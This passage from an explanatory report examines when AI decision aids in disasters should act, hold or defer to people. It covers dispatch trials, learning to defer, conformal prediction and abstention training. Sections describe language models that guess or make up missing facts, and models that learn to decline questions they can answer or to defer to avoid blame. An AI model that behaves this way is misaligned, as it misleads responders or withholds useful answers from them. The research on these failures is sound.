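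*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), a later Swedish trial, found a small benefit from showing dispatchers which patient a model rated most at risk. The trial covered 1,245 situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. Dispatchers saw the model's rating in about half, chosen at random. The trial counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved worst, or tied for worst.

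| Who chooses | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the model's advice | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the model's advice | 68.3% |
| The model when confident, dispatchers otherwise (calculated afterwards) | 71.8% |
| The model every time (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

The benefit of showing the advice is barely statistically significant. Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random seed used to fill in missing vital signs can make it non-significant.

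In the last two rows, handing the uncertain cases to dispatchers produced about the same result as letting the model decide everything, so the dispatchers were apparently no better than the model at those cases. They also took little notice of the model's confidence. The screen marked the model's choice in red when confidence was high and in orange when it was low. Dispatchers followed 81.7% of the red choices and 80.3% of the orange ones, although the model was right in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones.

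The trial may understate what people contribute, because before each comparison dispatchers excluded cases where something outside the model's score would determine the decision, such as an ambulance's location or a patient lying outdoors in the cold. Floods and earthquakes produce many such cases.

### People who accept bad advice

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite error in an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read summaries of invented calls to a crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI advice, neither group showed significant racial or religious bias. Some participants received advice from a model that the researchers had trained to recommend the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

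Clinicians and non-experts both made biased decisions when a biased model recommended calling the police. The odds that clinicians would call the police were about 1.5 times as high for a Black man as for a white man, and non-experts were swayed at least as much. The bias did not appear when the same model only flagged a risk of violence. Clinicians still paid some attention to flags from an unbiased model, so the milder wording did not make the advice useless.

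Studies in other fields have found larger effects. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), airline pilots chose an airport for a diverted flight. Six of the eight who received a flawed AI recommendation chose the recommended airport without considering traffic there, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

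These numbers may not carry over to disasters. The pilot study was very small, and the radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which encouraged them to trust the system. An incident commander has other sources, such as crews on the radio, but also less time to compare them.

Commanders also differ in how much information they accept. Catherwood (2022), in *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias*, assessed 19 British fire commanders in simulated incidents. Some accepted too little information and tended towards misses, while others accepted too much and tended towards false alarms. The same uncertain alert could therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on who is on duty.

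### What makes a handover usable

Most published guidance on handovers comes from aviation, space and robotics. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other sources. Among other things, a machine should warn the user early enough to adjust, explain the reasons for each action and its likely consequences, state whether the person or the machine is expected to act, and stay in a safe state if the handover fails. Only 3 of the 361 requirements concern telling people that a decision aid has reached its limits, which is when deferral begins.

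An AI system that gives its reason for a handover lets the person check it. The Copenhagen software gave no reason for its alerts, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence*. *Ethical concerns and strategies for implementing artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports a suggestion that such tools highlight the words or breathing patterns behind an alert, so that dispatchers can spot errors. However, Adam and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people worse at detecting a model's mistakes, so explanations need testing with the people who will use them.

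For a disaster, the message should also include the age of the data and a deadline. Suppose that a fire could reach Zone 12 at 11:00 p.m. Sending an alert takes 10 minutes and leaving takes an hour, so someone has to decide by 9:50. At 9:25, the commander could receive this:

Should an evacuation warning go to Zone 12? Your decision is due by 9:50 p.m., and if nobody answers by then, the warning will go out automatically. You are being asked because smoke has blocked the ridge camera since 8:50, the last aircraft report was at 8:15, and nobody has confirmed the flames that callers reported on Hill Road at 9:18 and 9:22. You can warn the zone now, send a crew to look, which takes about 15 minutes, or wait for the satellite map due at 9:35.

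The message describes the situation without recommending an answer, in line with the hotline experiment. It also gives the commander information for a rapid mental checklist of goals, likely consequences, and risks against benefits, which Cardiff University's *Improving decision-making in the emergency services* calls "decision controls". The researchers developed the checklist because commanders with traditional training tended to decide by intuition.

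More detail could make the message worse. Koenczoel, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Firefighters’ Individual Physical State in Enhanced Automated Respiratory Protection Monitoring*, tested 63 active incident commanders in a virtual-reality fire. Some had a display that showed each firefighter's physical strain alongside the usual air supply readings. The added information reduced the commanders' mental load in a moderately complex incident but increased it when a firefighter sent a mayday call. The commanders were using the display for the first time, and the study measured how demanding they found the task, not how well they decided.

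### Sixty cases an hour

Even a perfect message takes time to read. If a decision aid defers 60 cases an hour and each takes a person three minutes, the work will keep three people busy full time.

In practice, three reviewers are too few, because cases arrive in bursts and reviewers cannot use idle time from one lull to handle the next burst. The table below assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely around an average of three minutes.

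| Reviewers | Wait before someone opens a new case |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 90 minutes after three hours, and rising |
| 3 | Keeps rising, though more slowly |
| 4 | 1.5 minutes on average |
| 5 | About 20 seconds on average |

The operations section chief at the Eaton Fire received a request every two minutes. If each took three minutes to handle, the requests would have kept one and a half people busy. Degraded information adds to this workload. If smoke blocks the cameras' view and the number of cases deferred to people doubles, the agency needs at least six reviewers when it can least spare them.

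Overloaded reviewers who speed up catch fewer errors. Domfeh and Dancy describe an experiment in which people disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case, and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. The task was not a disaster decision, but crisis teams make a similar trade-off between speed and accuracy. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* found that groups working on an epidemic response noticed biases and began to correct them, then stopped in order to get quick results.

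An agency can reduce the number of decisions people have to make by grouping cases. For example, twelve calls from one street may need only one decision. Methods that learn when to hand a decision to a person can also reserve people's time for cases where human judgment is likely to improve the result.

### Must a person always decide?

One position is that a person must make every decision that puts lives at risk. Domfeh and Dancy argue that human judgment should remain central in complex emergencies. A legal argument for this position is that, as Dcruz and colleagues note, the law generally holds people responsible for decisions and treats machine learning as a tool. People also notice things that no sensor records, such as a bridge that looks unsafe.

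The opposing view is that some decisions are too fast or too numerous to hand to people. No one can review an earthquake alert before it goes out, and deferred cases can arrive faster than people can read them. Experts interviewed by Mavridou and colleagues said that a machine may sometimes need to take over from a person temporarily, especially under time pressure. By the Swedish trial's own measure, always following the model would have produced better choices than letting dispatchers overrule it.

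The disagreement is partly about when the person decides. Officials who set an alert threshold or a fallback rule in advance have already made a decision, but they cannot foresee every case, so someone still needs the authority to intervene. Decisions can also be partly automated. *Development of a human-machine mix for forecasting severe convective events* describes four years of trials in which US National Weather Service forecasters worked with four levels of automated guidance.

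The right arrangement also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Had Copenhagen's dispatchers acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each additional arrest. That may be worthwhile on a quiet day, when a dispatcher could recall an ambulance after a false alert. During an earthquake, sending those 28 ambulances might leave other patients waiting, so an agency might let the software dispatch on ordinary days and require a person's approval once ambulances run short. An evacuation order is much harder to reverse, and a commander with an hour to decide has time to question the software's advice.

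## Training a system to defer at the right moments

When its data are poor, a decision aid can act, hold (do nothing and ask nobody), or defer to a person. Deferring carries a risk even when the aid is unsure, because the hazard keeps moving while the person reviews the case. Designers therefore have to train the aid to defer only when the benefit of a review is likely to outweigh the harm from the delay.

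### Act, hold or defer

In the earlier cost-loss example, an evacuation order costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20. Suppose that a reviewer costs 0.1 and always finds out whether the fire is coming. If it is, a fraction q of the loss happens during the review. With a probability p of fire, the average costs are:

- 1 for ordering now
- 20p for holding
- 0.1 + p(1 + 20q) for deferring, because if the fire is coming, the town pays for the order as well as the loss during the delay

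| Situation | p | q | Order | Hold | Defer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire unlikely, quick review | 4% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | Defer |
| Fire fairly likely, slow review | 30% | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 3.4 | Order |
| Even chance of fire, quick review | 50% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.6 | Order |

Uncertainty alone is no reason to defer. In the last row, the aid is as unsure as it could be, but it should still order at once. A review would avoid an unnecessary order half the time, saving 0.5 on average, but the delay would lose 1 and using the reviewer would lose another 0.1.

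With a quick review (q = 0.1), deferring is the best choice when the chance of fire is between about 0.6% and 30%. With a slow one (q = 0.5), the range shrinks to between about 1% and 8%. If at least 85% of the loss would occur during the delay, as with earthquake alerts, deferring is never best, and the aid should order when the chance is above 5% and hold when it is below.

An agency can set the costs in advance and estimate q from how fast the hazard develops and how fast the agency's reviewers respond. The system has to be trained to produce a calibrated p and a realistic estimate of how often the reviewer will be right.

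### Chow's rule

The oldest method comes from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. In the form given by Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, a system earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If its answer is right with probability c, answering earns

c − λ(1 − c)

on average. This is positive, so answering is worthwhile, when

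c > λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 9, it needs to be more than 90% sure.

Chow's rule works with any model that gives calibrated probabilities, but it applies the same penalty to every kind of mistake. In the first row of the table, the aid gives a 96% probability that the fire is not coming. Even with a penalty of 9, the rule would have the aid answer "no fire" instead of deferring, although deferring has about a quarter of the expected loss of holding. Separate penalties for misses and false alarms would solve this.

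The rule also scores every abstention 0, whether the question then goes to an experienced analyst or to no one.

### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras and colleagues, proposed training the model on the results of the whole system, including the cases a person decides. In this approach, called learning to defer, each training case needs the right answer and the answer that the person gave. Let r be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. The loss on one case is

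(1 − r) × [model wrong] + r × [person wrong],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The loss is lowest, on average, when the system defers exactly those cases in which the person is more likely than the model to be right.

This can reverse the decisions that Chow's rule would make. Suppose a damage-mapping program grades two buildings and an analyst is available.

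| Building | Model's chance of being right | Analyst's chance of being right | Chow's rule with an 80% threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In deep shadow | 70% | 60% | Defer | Model answers |
| Half-built before the earthquake | 85% | 95% | Model answers | Defer |

The analyst can't see any more in the shadow than the model can, so deferring to the analyst there would make the result worse. But the analyst recognises a building site, which the model may misclassify as damage.

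A network cannot learn directly from this loss, because a small adjustment to the network usually leaves every answer, and so the loss, unchanged. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), by Mozannar and Sontag, replaced it with a smooth substitute. The network has one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary categories. Each training case raises the score of the correct category, and also raises the score of "defer" if the person answered correctly. In use, the system defers when "defer" scores highest. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training this way leads to the same rule as minimizing the original loss.

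The reviewer's accuracy matters in the fire example too. If the reviewer is right only 80% of the time, whether or not the fire is coming, the cost of deferring in the first row of the cost table rises from 0.22 to 0.55, which is still less than the cost of holding. At 65% accuracy, it rises to 0.79, barely below the 0.8 for doing nothing. In the Swedish ambulance trial, handing the uncertain cases to dispatchers brought no improvement.

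Reviews also require money and attention. According to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee. Consulting the perfect reviewer in the first row cuts the loss from 0.8 to 0.12 for a fee of 0.1.

### Tired reviewers and long queues

Most methods assume that the person the system defers to is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. A commander's reliability may well drop more than that by the fourteenth hour of a fire.

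Mou and colleagues gave the deferral part of the network a running record of whether the person's recent answers were right, then tested it with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time.

| Task | Standard learning to defer | With the running record |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting everyday images, for the annotator whose accuracy fell sharply | 90.4% correct | 93.7% correct |
| Finding abnormalities in chest X-rays, over a working week | 0.792 | 0.836 |
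| Detecting hate speech, with steadily declining expert accuracy | 90.7% correct | 92.1% correct |

The X-ray score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. For that test, the researchers exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller. The image result is more convincing because the gain was still 3.8 percentage points when the researchers replayed the annotator's actual answers.

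In a disaster, nobody may know for hours whether a decision was right, so a running record would often be empty. This may not matter much, since removing the record in the image test lowered the score by at most 0.36 points. The drop was small because the network had already learned how accuracy usually changed over a session. The record became more useful when a person didn't follow the usual pattern.

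Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the system can measure a person's performance only on the cases it defers to that person. If it stops deferring to someone who is tired, it cannot detect that they have since slept. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check, and in a disaster these should be cases where a mistake would do little harm.

Reviewers also become less useful as their queue grows, even if their judgement stays good. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a threshold that changes with the queue. The system defers an answer when its chance of being right is below

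1 − M/c,

where c is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of adding a case to the queue, including the delay to later cases. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 10. With an empty queue, M might be 1, and the system defers anything below 90%. If a long queue raises M to 4, it defers only below 60%, and answers between 60% and 90% go out without review.

Lowering the confidence threshold for review when reviewers are scarce is the right use of their time, but it changes what an unreviewed answer means. The lack of a review flag implies at least 90% confidence on a quiet morning, but might imply only 60% at the height of a flood. Responders should be able to see the current threshold. Otherwise, they will trust the system most when it sends the fewest uncertain answers for review.

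Saketos and colleagues also deal with the lack of feedback on unreviewed answers. If the system overestimates its accuracy early on, nothing in those answers will correct it. Their algorithm therefore starts by assuming that the model is unreliable and defers often, then defers less as reviews come back. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions, and assumed that experts are always right and that a given confidence level always corresponds to the same accuracy. Degraded information breaks the second assumption. Answers with 80% confidence might be right 80% of the time when every camera is working, but only 50% of the time after the cameras fail.

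*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows for experts who come and go and whose reliability changes, which would suit an operations centre that changes shifts and borrows staff from other agencies. But most methods that account for workload learn from a fixed set of past records, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). These methods would start a disaster with what they had learned about reviewers on ordinary days.

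### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a range or set of possible answers, with a guarantee of how often that range or set will include the correct answer. It works with any model, however poor, because it relies on the model's past errors.

Suppose that a model forecasts river heights, and an agency has kept 99 past floods out of its training data. To get a 90% range:

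1. Run the model on the 99 floods and record how far each forecast was from the true height.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th. Suppose it is 1.2 metres.
4. Add and subtract 1.2 metres from each new forecast.

If the next flood is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th error on the list. In general, a range built for an error rate α satisfies

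P(truth is inside the range) ≥ 1 − α.

The range gives a simple rule for deferral. If homes flood at 7 metres and the forecast is 5 metres, the range of 3.8 to 6.2 metres is entirely below the danger level, so the aid can answer. If the forecast is 6 metres, the range extends to 7.2 metres, so the aid should consider deferring. The decision also depends on how much harm a delay would cause.

The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the past ones, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. A major disaster is likely to violate this. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage falls when more of the new cases come from a difficult group. Suppose that the ranges include the truth in 95% of ordinary floods and 45% of extreme ones. If 90% of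 past floods were ordinary, overall coverage was

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%,

as promised. In a season when 80% of floods are extreme, coverage drops to 55%, although neither the model nor the method has changed.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied models with a 90% coverage target to data affected by COVID-19. Coverage was between 84% and nearly 100% in validation, but ranged from 12% to 100% on the later data, depending on the task. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in every task, so they could not distinguish the catastrophic failures from the harmless changes. An adaptive method restored average coverage but made the predictions much less informative.

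*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) offers a partial remedy by giving more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new ones, so that a forecast for an extreme storm depends mainly on errors in earlier extreme storms. To set the weights, the agency must know how much more common each kind of input has become, or have many new cases from which to estimate this, and it has neither in the first hour of a disaster.

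Reweighting old floods also assumes that the same inputs still imply the same outcomes. That may hold when a storm is larger than usual, but not when a sensor breaks. If a gauge sticks at 3 metres, a reading of 3 metres no longer implies the same outcome as it did in the past data, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

*Spatio-Temporal Wildfire Prediction using Multi-Modal Data* (2022) used conformal methods to produce sets of possible wildfire outcomes. The bound on the probability that a set contains the true outcome depends on how well the model estimates its errors and how strongly those errors are related. *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (2026) used a variant that limits the share of burning land a map misses. Only about 5% of the pixels in its data were on fire, so models rarely gave a pixel a high probability of fire. With ordinary probability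 thresholds, maps from three kinds of model captured between 7% and 72% of the fire. The conformal thresholds raised this by 23 to 87 percentage points.

This large improvement required no change to the models. But the size of the marked area matters as much as the coverage, because a map that marked the whole county would cover 100% of the fire. The guarantee also depends on the next fire resembling those in the data, and a fire like the Eaton Fire might not.

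### Training on broken data

A model trained only on clean data has no basis for recognising when bad data should make it defer. AI models usually work best on data of about the same quality as their training data, according to *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study for the US Department of Homeland Security. The obvious remedy is to degrade the training data in the same ways that disasters degrade incoming data.

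| Kind of degradation | What to do to the training data | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Remove whole feeds, more often when the hazard is severe | A silent gauge on a rising river is not a sign of calm |
| Stale | Deliver readings late, with their true age | An old fire perimeter is a poor guide to where the fire is now |
| Wrong | Corrupt sensors that share a link or power supply at the same moment | Agreement between linked sensors is weak evidence |
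| Conflicting | Make one source out of date and leave another correct | One new sighting can outweigh several old ones |

The flood study that compared ways of handling missing weather data used the first of these methods, but it removed feeds at random rather than during the worst storms.

Training examples need to reflect that sensors sharing equipment can fail together. Suppose a programmer makes each of three sensors fail in 10% of training examples, independently of the others. All three will fail together in only 1 example out of 1,000. If the sensors share a communications link that fails in 10% of examples, all three will fail together in 1 out of 10. With independent faults, the pattern behind the false Nevada earthquake would appear in training a hundred times too rarely, and the model would learn that three matching readings are almost always right. To avoid this, the programmer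 needs a list of which sensors share which equipment.

The model also needs the age of each reading as a separate input. Suppose a report of an open road is right 95% of the time when fresh and 55% of the time when five hours old. If half of the training reports are fresh, half are five hours old, and the model has no age input, the best it can do is treat every report as 75% reliable. That estimate is calibrated on average but too low for fresh reports and too high for old ones. With age as an input, the model can learn both rates.

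A system should measure a reading's age from when it was taken, not from when it arrived. Barr and colleagues point out that when a network recovers after a blackout, sensors may deliver a day's stored readings all at once, and that models are not usually built to handle this. A model that assumes the last reading to arrive is the most recent might replace a current river level with yesterday's. The training data should therefore include bursts of old readings that arrive late and out of order.

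Damaged examples should keep what happened as their label, such as whether the fire reached the town, rather than all being labeled "defer". The model can then learn how much each kind of damage should lower its confidence, and the three-way calculation can determine whether to act, hold or defer. Losing one camera out of ten might barely change the probability, while losing the only camera facing the town could change it enough to justify an order. A model trained with a "defer" label on both would learn to defer whenever any information is missing.

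Barr and colleagues recommend that systems alert users when data are too old or too poor to support a reliable answer, and name any crucial missing data. They also recommend identifying substitutes in advance, such as farm drones that could replace broken cameras. They found no off-the-shelf product that handles missing or degraded data in a way that suits non-technical users. They based their recommendations on research and workshops with emergency managers, but did not test whether the recommendations improve decisions.

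### Why language models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models are trained and tested in ways that reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained for high scores will learn to guess rather than admit it doesn't know.

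The main test of this habit is Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* (2025). It combines 20 datasets, mixing answerable questions with more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise or leave out essential facts. Others concern events after the model's training, so its answer may be stale. A separate language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched those of human graders on 88% of a sample.

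Larger models were hardly any better than small ones at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step lowered their rate of correct abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. When a question was missing facts, the models often made them up and answered anyway. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Giving one model more time to reason made its answers more accurate but didn't make it abstain more often, and on one dataset it abstained less.

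That last result is worrying for emergencies. An agency that replaces an older model with a reasoning model might see better answers in every demonstration, where the questions have answers, but worse behaviour when half the reports are missing.

The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes, but newer evidence points the same way. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models from six families. All of them recognised unanswerable questions less reliably than the 83 people in a comparison group. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was also wider in the reasoning models than in versions of the same models without reasoning training.

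The models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, but then kept going. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models contain internal signs that a problem is unsolvable, but their answers do not reflect them.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore changed the reward to penalise reasoning that continues after the model has established whether crucial information is missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average, preserved the models' ability to answer and shortened their reasoning by 44%. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on road reports or radio transcripts. The retrained models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

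Prompting can help without retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a prompt describing when a model should not answer, and abstention improved with little increase in unnecessary refusals. An agency could do this today, though the researchers doubt that it addresses the underlying problem.

### Rewards for confidence and for silence

One way to discourage guessing is to make the model state its confidence and reward it for being calibrated. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

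correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the stated confidence. (This q has nothing to do with the cost of delay.) Suppose an answer is right 60% of the time. If the model states 90%, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27. If it states 60%, the average is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. Honesty pays better, and a more accurate answer with an honest confidence pays better still.

The researchers trained the model on questions, some of which had evidence missing, much as a disaster-response system might be missing sensor data. Each question came with paragraphs of evidence, and the researchers removed none, one or both of the two needed to answer it. On similar test questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and accuracy hardly changed. On other kinds of question, the method still reduced the gap, from 0.46 to 0.21,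 but the model was far from calibrated.

The alternative is to reward silence directly, using the scores behind Chow's rule. This can go badly wrong. Suppose that a model is right 55% of the time and loses 4.5 points for each error. If it answers everything, it averages

0.55 − 0.45 × 4.5 ≈ −1.5

points a question. It would do best to answer only when it is more than 82% sure, but refusing everything scores 0, which is already a great improvement. Che and colleagues found that training can push a model to this point and leave it there. Once the model almost never answers, it almost never earns a reward for being right, so there is little to draw it back.

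In one experiment, a small model's typical probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps, even though it still answered the same questions correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. A larger model's probability of answering also collapsed, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The average score rises during such a collapse, so engineers who watch only the score would think training was going well.

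Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, then applying a confidence threshold for deferring only when the model is in use. This also suits disasters because the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how fast the hazard is moving and how long the queue is, all of which can change within an hour. If the threshold is separate from the model, an agency can change it without retraining.

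The reported confidence has to be precise enough to compare with a commander's threshold. A model that reports only multiples of 10% cannot help if that threshold is 5%. Language models tend to favour round numbers, and *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward for finer distinctions.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), the user states the required accuracy in the prompt. For a target of p, a wrong answer loses p/(1 − p) points, which is 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. An earlier attempt had failed because models ignored the target. He and colleagues traced this to a standard training step that rescales the scores of several answers to the same question. When those answers earn only two different scores, rescaling removes the effect of the penalty's size, so a wrong answer counts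 the same whatever target the user set.

Without that step, and with a schedule that gradually reduced the largest penalties, a single model learned to follow the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. It did not learn to decline every question, perhaps because its training included many low targets at which answering is worthwhile. But its accuracy still fell short of the 90% target. Raising the target in the prompt makes the model more cautious without guaranteeing that accuracy, so an agency would need to test each target on its own data.

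### Too few disasters

The most basic objection to this training is that severe disasters are too rare to learn from. In conformal prediction with n past cases, even a range as wide as the largest past error is guaranteed only an n/(n + 1) chance of containing the next outcome. A county with 12 major fires on record can therefore get a guarantee of at most 92%. A 99% guarantee would require 99 past fires, all of them similar to the next one.

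Agencies can pool records from many places, as Google did with its river model, and make many damaged copies of each recorded disaster. A model would learn a lot about missing feeds from a thousand versions of the Eaton Fire with different feeds removed, but it would still see only one way that a fire spread. A designer who counted the copies as a thousand fires would be far too confident in the result.

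Dispatch records from ordinary emergencies can also supply some of the missing training data. They can show how accurate reviewers are, how long they take and how well they perform late in a shift. What a system learns about reviewers may carry over to a disaster better than what it learns about the hazard.

### Labels made in hindsight

Training a system to defer also requires knowing what a person would have decided at the time. After a disaster, investigators know where the fire went and may have satellite maps that no commander saw. If they use this information to label each moment with the right decision, the labels show how well a person would decide with all the facts.

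A model trained on such labels will overestimate its reviewers' accuracy. Suppose reviewers looking back are right 95% of the time, while a commander deciding on the night would have been right 65%. In the first row of the cost table, deferring would appear to cost 0.30 when it would really cost 0.79, so the system would defer far too often.

Records made during a disaster are a better source of training labels than later accounts, but they are often incomplete, as they were for the Eaton Fire. A log of proposed evacuations and the commander's decisions would also supply usable labels if it included what was on screen at the time. Exercises can supply more if participants see, at each moment, only the information that had arrived by then.

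### Deferring to avoid blame

A system may also learn to defer when a mistake would attract blame, whether or not a person would do better. A training loss that counts the software's own errors but not the reviewer's errors or the harm from delay produces this behavior without any intention on the software's part. Under such a loss, deferring in the second row of the cost table would add nothing to the software's penalty, while the town would lose 3.4 instead of 1.

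A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to choose a training loss that penalizes errors more than deferral. A model trained to imitate past decisions will also learn to defer too often if staff sent difficult ones up the chain to protect themselves. The closest experimental evidence is the collapse in Che et al., where a model learned to decline questions it could answer because training penalized errors but not declining.

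Training should score the system on the whole outcome, as learning to defer does in principle. If the system defers an evacuation question and nobody answers before the deadline, the training data should record any loss that follows, just as if the system had chosen to hold off on evacuating.

An agency may have good reason to send some decisions to a person even when the software is expected to produce the better outcome. The law may require it, or residents may not accept an order that no official approved. The agency should write these exceptions as explicit rules. If they are mixed into the training data, nobody will be able to tell whether the system deferred because the law required it or to avoid blame.

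### What researchers have tried on disaster data

| Method | Tests on disaster or emergency data | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral below a confidence threshold | Ambulance dispatch in Sweden, calculated after the trial | Question answering |
| Learning to defer | Apparently none | Images, chest X-rays, hate speech |
| Deferral that adjusts to the queue | Apparently none | Mathematics and medical questions |
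| Conformal prediction | Past wildfires | COVID-19 data |
| Training with missing feeds | Past river flows | Questions with evidence removed |
| Training with linked sensor faults | Apparently none | – |
| Rewards for calibrated confidence or abstention | Apparently none | Mathematics, science and general knowledge |

The methods that have been tested on disasters estimate a hazard or its uncertainty, using data from past weather, fires and floods. The methods that have not been tested on disasters mostly need records of what people decided and when, which few agencies keep. Ambulance dispatch would be a sensible place to start testing these, because it has real deadlines, tired reviewers and queues, and enough cases to show within months whether a system defers the right ones.

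## Checking that a system defers well before a disaster tests it

Agencies usually see a decision aid demonstrated with every feed working. To find out what it does when feeds fail, they can run a replay test, which gives the aid recorded data from a past disaster, limited at each moment to what had arrived by then. Replay tests are cheap and put nobody at risk, but a careless one can make poor software look good.

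### How to run a replay test

Suppose a county wants to test an evacuation aid on a fire from last year.

1. Collect all the data from that night, with two times for each item: when someone observed it and when it reached the command post.
2. Write down which decisions to score, the probability at which the aid should order an evacuation, and the fallback rule. Do this before running anything.
3. Give the aid each item at the time it arrived. Every few minutes, record the aid's probability and whether it acts, holds or defers.
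4. Run the night again with feeds missing, delayed or frozen at their last value. Feeds that share a link or power supply should fail together.
5. For each deferral, have a person decide from the same information, and record the answer and how long it took.
6. Compare the decisions with what happened, and with those of a simple rule, such as warning every zone next to one under an evacuation order.

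The arrival times of readings matter in a replay. On the Guadalupe River, readings took 6 or 7 minutes to reach forecasters while the water rose about a foot every 5 minutes. A replay that releases each reading when the gauge took it would give the aid data on more than a foot of rise that no forecaster had yet seen.

A replay can also show whether a failure comes from bad software or missing data. Satellite maps showed the Eaton Fire spreading west before 10 p.m., but the commanders didn't have them. A tester could run the aid on that night's data with and without the maps. The county needs the map feed if the aid recommends warning the west only when it has the maps, and different software if it never recommends the warning.

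The test set has to include nights without a disaster, because a system that always orders an evacuation would get a perfect score on a set of twenty disasters. The most useful of these nights are near misses, such as a windy night when a fire burned close to a town but never reached it.

If the aid asks for a crew to check a road that nobody checked at the time, the recording won't contain the result. The tester can leave the request unanswered or work out a plausible reply from later investigations, and should report which they did. A recording also can't show how many residents would have left if the order had come at midnight.

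### How hindsight leaks in

Archived data are often cleaner than the live feed was. Graff reports that the US Geological Survey (USGS) removed the false Nevada earthquake from its website moments after the alert, so a tester who later built a replay from the official list of earthquakes would find nothing for that morning. The software would stay silent and pass because it had no data to misread. A fair test needs the raw signals, including those that engineers have since marked as faulty.

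Later corrections cause the same problem but are harder to notice. A rainfall total for 2 a.m. may include gauges that reported the next day, and a fire perimeter labelled 9 p.m. may come from an image that analysts processed at midnight. The best protection is to save every feed as it arrives, including its faults, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

Training data can also leak the outcome to a language model. Recent text probably includes reports of the Eaton Fire and which side of Altadena burned. In a replay set at 11 p.m., a model trained on that text might recommend evacuating the west because of what happened later. Removing names and dates helps, but the model may still identify the event from a description of a canyon fire above a foothill town in a January windstorm.

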